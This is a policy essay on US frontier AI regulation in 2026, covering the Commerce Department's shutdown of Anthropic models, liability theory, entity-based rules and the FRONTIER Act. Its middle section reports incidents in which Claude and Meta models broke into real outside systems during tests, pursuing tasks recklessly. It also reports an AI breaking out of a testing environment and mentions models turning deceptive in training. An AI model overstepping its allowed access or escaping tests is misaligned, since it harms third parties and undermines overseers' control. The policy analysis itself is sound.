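On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which govern what Americans may send abroad or share with foreigners. Anthropic said the department's directive barred any foreign national from using either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the directive. The stated reason was national security. According to DW, the government had identified potential vulnerabilities that could let people misuse the technology.

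Anthropic executives then held talks with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, and to cooperate with the government. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not work out from that explanation what might get its own model blocked.

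In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Chilson and Thierer (2026) condemned the order two days after it came out, though they had no sympathy for Anthropic's politics. They wrote that no firm had done more "to whip up a panic about frontier model capabilities", and they quoted David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who accuses the company of using fear to capture its regulators. They noted that only days earlier Anthropic had called on governments to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Many people online thought the company deserved the order.

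Chilson and Thierer objected because the same thing could happen to any developer. All software has flaws that need patching, so if one undisclosed flaw is enough to take a model off the market, no company can know when it is safe to release a model. They expected developers to hold back new models. The FDA is slow, but companies can at least plan around it. They wrote that taking a model off the market this way was more like the FDA suddenly ordering everyone to stop drinking milk without saying why.

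They also suggested it was plausible that Anthropic would see the order as a partial win, because it set a precedent for the licensing they say the company wants. This is a stretch, since Anthropic lost its best models for more than two weeks, shortly after filing to go public.

Ball compares Anthropic's treatment in June with the way the FDA reviews drugs. The FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons listed in its statute. It must explain its decision in writing, and the company can appeal, eventually to a court. Anthropic had none of those protections. Ball says he isn't asking for an FDA for AI, and he wants Congress to pass a law that restrains both industry and government. But his comparison is awkward for Chilson and Thierer's May essay. If the realistic alternative to formal approval is sometimes a letter from the commerce secretary, approval looks better than it did when the alternative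 was freedom to release a model.

### How their position changed

In 2023 Chilson and Thierer wrote, "We do not need a new agency to govern AI." They wanted existing agencies to fill any gaps. They also called mandatory transparency a trap, arguing that audits of algorithms are subjective and soon out of date.

Thierer changed his position first, without Chilson. In testimony in September 2025, he offered a preemption plan that left the safety of frontier models to federal bodies, and he said Congress could give NIST and CAISI more authority and money for the job. He was also open to federal transparency rules, another departure from 2023. Giving the job to NIST, an existing agency, doesn't contradict the 2023 position on new agencies, but it is still a change because CAISI examines the model itself, regardless of how anyone uses it.

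His reasons had more to do with the states than with the models. According to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, when Representative Laurel Lee asked him why the two bodies should have more authority, he answered that states were writing highly technical rules without the capacity or information to do it well. His written statement added that state officials lack access to classified intelligence. These are good reasons to prefer federal to state oversight if frontier models must be overseen, but they don't explain why oversight is necessary.

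In May 2026 Chilson and Thierer jointly endorsed a modest federal role. They said government could support voluntary testing, help develop standards, share information and respond quickly to concrete threats. They also thought it reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful models. In June, while Anthropic's models were offline, they asked Congress for "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards and transparent procedures. They wanted civilian authorities in charge and warned against letting "the military-industrial complex" take over.

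The June episode explains much of that last step. Voluntary testing depended on an executive order that promised no mandatory licensing, yet the Commerce Department demanded a license ten days later. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned of something similar on May 26, just after the White House called off the signing of an earlier version. They wrote that without an orderly process, the government would improvise under pressure and overreach. A statute of the kind Chilson and Thierer want would restrict the government at least as much as it would restrict developers.

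They haven't said which models it would cover, whether testing would become mandatory, who would write the standards or what would happen to a model that failed. Their May essay rules out making developers prove safety before release, but not a power to recall a dangerous model afterwards, with published reasons and a right of appeal. Such a power would fit their 2023 paper, which counted existing agencies' recall powers among the reasons not to create a new agency. It would be little use, though, once a model's weights were public.

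Congress has given them chances to be more specific. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, ten days before the essay that asked Congress to act, but the essay doesn't mention it. On June 30 Chilson testified to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee. According to the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "American Global Competitiveness at 250"* (2026), the ten bills on the agenda dealt with subjects such as robotics, quantum computing and open-source AI, and none was a general frontier-safety law. On July 23 Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft and covers the development of advanced models. Neither Chilson nor Thierer appears to have taken a public position on the draft or the FRONTIER Act.

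Thierer has been much clearer about what he rejects. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked it in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). By their account, the bill would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet department to monitor and control the technology, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. They also accuse Sanders of contradicting himself, because he had earlier proposed that the public take half of the big AI companies and share the profits, which a pause would shrink. That objection is weak, because someone can want a share of the profits from today's AI and still want to stop companies from building something much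 more dangerous.

Their main argument is again about what would be lost under a restriction. They cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. The figure is an imperfect measure of that loss because it counts what investors plan to spend rather than what the public would gain. It also wouldn't do much to persuade the bill's supporters, who think the money is funding the development of dangerous AI.

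## Why frontier-risk advocates say it falls short

Frontier-risk advocates want rules aimed at the developers or models most likely to cause catastrophic harm. Few of them object to prosecuting a fraudster who uses a chatbot, but they argue that punishing harm afterwards works badly when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for or starts inside the company that built the model.

Frontier-risk advocates disagree about the remedy. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) of Third Way, a center-left think tank, calls for a mandatory pre-release check that would keep any model that fails off the market. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), instead proposes binding safety standards and permanent federal examiners, like the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks.

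### When the harm is more than a company can pay

A company that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, but only up to the amount it owns. Economists call a defendant who can't pay in full "judgment-proof".

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a $200 million precaution that removes the risk is well worth buying. But if the developer has only $50 billion, no court can take more than that from it. Its own expected loss is a thousandth of $50 billion, or $50 million, so a developer that considered only its own finances would refuse to spend $200 million on the precaution.

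If the developer instead had $2 trillion, it could pay for all the harm, so its expected liability would be the full $1 billion and it would buy the precaution. The precaution pays for itself once a company has $200 billion to lose, and Google's parent company is worth far more than that. The objection is therefore strong for small labs but much weaker for the largest companies, which somewhat weakens the case for proposals that cover only those companies.

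Even a wealthy company will take the precaution only if it thinks it is likely enough to lose in court. If the $2 trillion company puts its chance of losing at one in ten, its expected liability falls to $100 million and it refuses the precaution too. Chilson and Smith's 2025 proposal would limit what developers owe when third parties misuse their models. For that kind of harm, a tight enough limit would give a rich developer the same incentives as a poor one. Under ARI's blueprint, by contrast, a developer that passed a federal examination would get no protection from lawsuits.

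Someone on Chilson's side could dispute the 1 in 1,000 probability. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review published in Reason in early 2026, Chilson complains that predictions of AI catastrophe rest on thought experiments and extrapolation. The 1 in 1,000 figure is also a guess, and no better founded. If the true chance is below 1 in 5,000, the precaution costs more than it saves, and nobody can measure the risk that finely. But a developer that doesn't know the odds still has a lopsided incentive, because it keeps the profits if all goes well and can lose only what it owns if it doesn't.

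Compulsory insurance could partly fix this. In the example, the $50 billion developer would need another $150 billion of cover to reach the break-even point, and this would work only if the insurer charged less to developers that took the precaution. That is a lot of cover for a risk with no claims history. The insurer would also have to inspect the developer before anything went wrong, which amounts to a private form of ex ante regulation. Chilson and Thierer might prefer that to public regulation, but they would probably dislike making the insurance compulsory.

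Executives can be punished personally under criminal law, so they can't escape it through the company's bankruptcy. However, prosecutors usually have to prove intent or recklessness, which is difficult when no rule specified what care the executive had to take. It is easier to convict someone of lying to a safety regulator, but this is only possible if such a regulator exists.

### Harm before there is a deployer

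Chilson and Thierer look first to whoever misused a model or put it into a product. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan think this misses the most worrying risks. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that if a model becomes deceptive, it probably does so during training, and the business that later buys it has little chance of noticing. The business may even be the victim, and a rule about how customers use a model does little to stop the model from defrauding them.

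Other dangers might never involve a customer. A foreign government might steal an unreleased training method, or a developer might use its best model to trade on financial markets for its own profit. A developer might also use a badly behaved model to build or monitor its successors, and so pass its faults on to them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to rules that depend on the model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at math and coding but almost certainly fell below that threshold.

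Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research, whatever models it makes. American regulators already supervise many banks this way, because a bank's products change constantly and a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly leave open what a covered company would have to do. They think some disclosure is warranted, and they mention inspections like those at nuclear plants as the other extreme, without endorsing them.

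Part of the frontier-risk advocates' argument supports Chilson and Thierer. The advocates say rules on use can burden innovation more than rules on developers, and cite a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709. By their reading, it could have made an employer write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. Chilson and Thierer also oppose such paperwork. Their approach applies only after a harm occurs, so it avoids this criticism, but it doesn't address the advocates' criticism about training.

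Chilson's fullest reply on dangerous AI is his Reason review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and that governments must stop its development. Chilson answers that predicting the world is different from steering it. Google Maps, for example, can predict a commute but can't drive the car. He writes that language models only predict, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans use traditional techniques that engineers can interpret. He adds that even a very capable AI would have to deal with markets and societies that react to it, and that no amount of computing power makes these fully predictable.

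The claim about agents was already doubtful when he made it. In many agents, the language model itself makes the plan, and fairly simple software passes its instructions to other programs.

Events later in the year made the claim harder to defend. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN (August 2026) reported a similar incident at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

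Chilson's point about complex systems holds up better. These break-ins fell far short of an AI taking over the world, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. His review also lists cybersecurity among the "real risks" that deserve thoughtful governance. But most of the proposals here are far milder than those in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so a good reply to the book may not address ARI's position.

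A harm-based approach could still cover these incidents without a separate deployer, since Anthropic was using the models itself, but it is less clear which law would apply. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access without authorization. A model isn't a legal person, and if the staff believed the targets were simulated, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. The owners of the systems could sue Anthropic for negligence over the configuration mistake. But many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so an owner who had only paid for a clean-up might recover nothing. Product defect law also fits poorly, because the company was running a test rather than selling a product.

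Under Chilson and Thierer's procedure, Congress could close this gap with a narrow rule. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, contains a similar provision that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. That provision fits a harm-based approach quite well, but the draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies.

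A liability rule still requires an injury. If the network connection had been set up correctly, the same reckless models would have attacked only simulated targets, and no outsider would have had a claim, even though the models' behavior would have been almost as serious a warning.

### Models that nobody can recall

When a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can strip out its safeguards and run it privately. Punishing misuse then depends on catching the misuser, who may live in a country that won't extradite or may not care about punishment.

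Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their plan doesn't solve this either. Abilities that only the richest companies can build today may later appear in models from many smaller developers, below any sensible spending threshold. They say they have no "very good answer" if those abilities include help with biological weapons. Strict limits on possessing these models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such limits would work without intensive cooperation between governments. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by giving its defenders frontier models.

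Thierer had raised similar doubts about international control in a 2023 R Street study, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He argued that a worldwide ban or a global regulator would fail because governments wouldn't give up a technology their rivals were building. He preferred ongoing communication between countries and developers, agreements on specific malicious uses, and informal standards from professional bodies.

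His point about rivals also weakens the case for any purely American rule on open weights, since a foreign developer can publish its own. But such a rule could still delay the release of a dangerous model. If an American developer is six months ahead of its foreign competitors and finds that its model is dangerous, keeping the weights private gives hospitals and power companies up to six months to prepare. Informal standards could achieve the same delay, but only if every leading developer followed them.

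### What officials don't hear about

Thierer relies on trial and error, which works less well when companies don't disclose the results. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The groups asked for mandatory, independent audits.

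ARI's blueprint singles out AI that does AI research, because it could speed up progress in every dangerous area and advance faster than the rules. Developers would file confidential reports every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a major change, much as listed companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They would disclose, for instance, how much computing power went to research that AI did on its own and what share of the results a human had examined.

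Under the blueprint, no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. Lawsuits discourage disclosure, since a plaintiff's lawyer would look for a company's records of its near misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a similar problem with any law that applies only to models with known dangerous properties, because it would reward developers for not looking for those properties.

In October the Federal Trade Commission, where Chilson used to work, provided the best evidence for his side. The agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, October 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify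 in expanding AI safety probe*). The agency was using its longstanding authority over unfair or deceptive practices, so it didn't need Congress to pass an AI law. Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

A subpoena is most useful when officials already know what to ask about, and by October Anthropic had published its own account of the break-ins. Consumer protection law is also an imperfect fit. A developer that exaggerates its safeguards may well have deceived its customers, but a company hacked by its model may never have been a customer. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company disobeys.

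Since 2025, Thierer has been open to federal transparency rules, which partly answers this objection. How fully it does so depends on whether the rules would cover failures inside a company as well as models on sale, and he hasn't said whether they would.

### The middle ground in law

California, New York and Illinois already have laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. California's law, SB 53, was enacted in September 2025 and also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These duties apply before any harm occurs, but developers don't need permission to release a model. ARI objects that the state laws don't guarantee that a framework is adequate, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak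 one and following it.

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would have "federalized" the three laws, according to a document from Trahan's office quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it net-negative as written because it would override so many state laws.

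The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in July. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter, said at the time that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

The bill as introduced covers developers based on both computing power and company size. A "large" developer has trained a frontier model, or started to, and over the past three years has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed private organization would also judge whether the framework was good enough. If that organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have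 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model even during development, according to Sexton. He complains that nobody would have to decide before release whether a model should come out.

Chilson and Thierer insist that safety evaluations count benefits, so one definition in the bill should appeal to them. It treats precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But this test can let a developer skip a precaution that is worth its cost. If the earlier model, with an expected harm of $1 billion, had expected benefits of $5 billion, it would pass without the $200 million precaution, even though the precaution would prevent five times its cost in expected harm.

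The bill only partly addresses open weights. A developer that releases a model's weights might have to reassess the model's catastrophic risk, because the bill lists such a release as an example of a substantial modification. But the bill lets regulators only raise its thresholds for computing power and company size, not lower them. If dangerous abilities came to require much less computing power or money, the models that had them could fall outside the law. ARI's blueprint would let the regulator adjust the computing threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.

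By early December Trahan had revised the bill. Obernolte was still talking to her but hadn't formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, so Chilson and Thierer would not get the preemption they want. They would presumably like Senator Adam Schiff's rival MONITOR Act even less, because it requires approval before an advanced model is released.

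Meanwhile, the White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed one set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explain in *What's In A Name?* On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters (December 2026), *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

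This resembles the company-run auditing that Chilson and Thierer recommended in 2022, but with much more government pressure. Two weeks before the signing, ARI and its allies had objected that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A company probably wouldn't break any law by dropping its auditor, but if it had told customers that an independent auditor was checking its models, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception.
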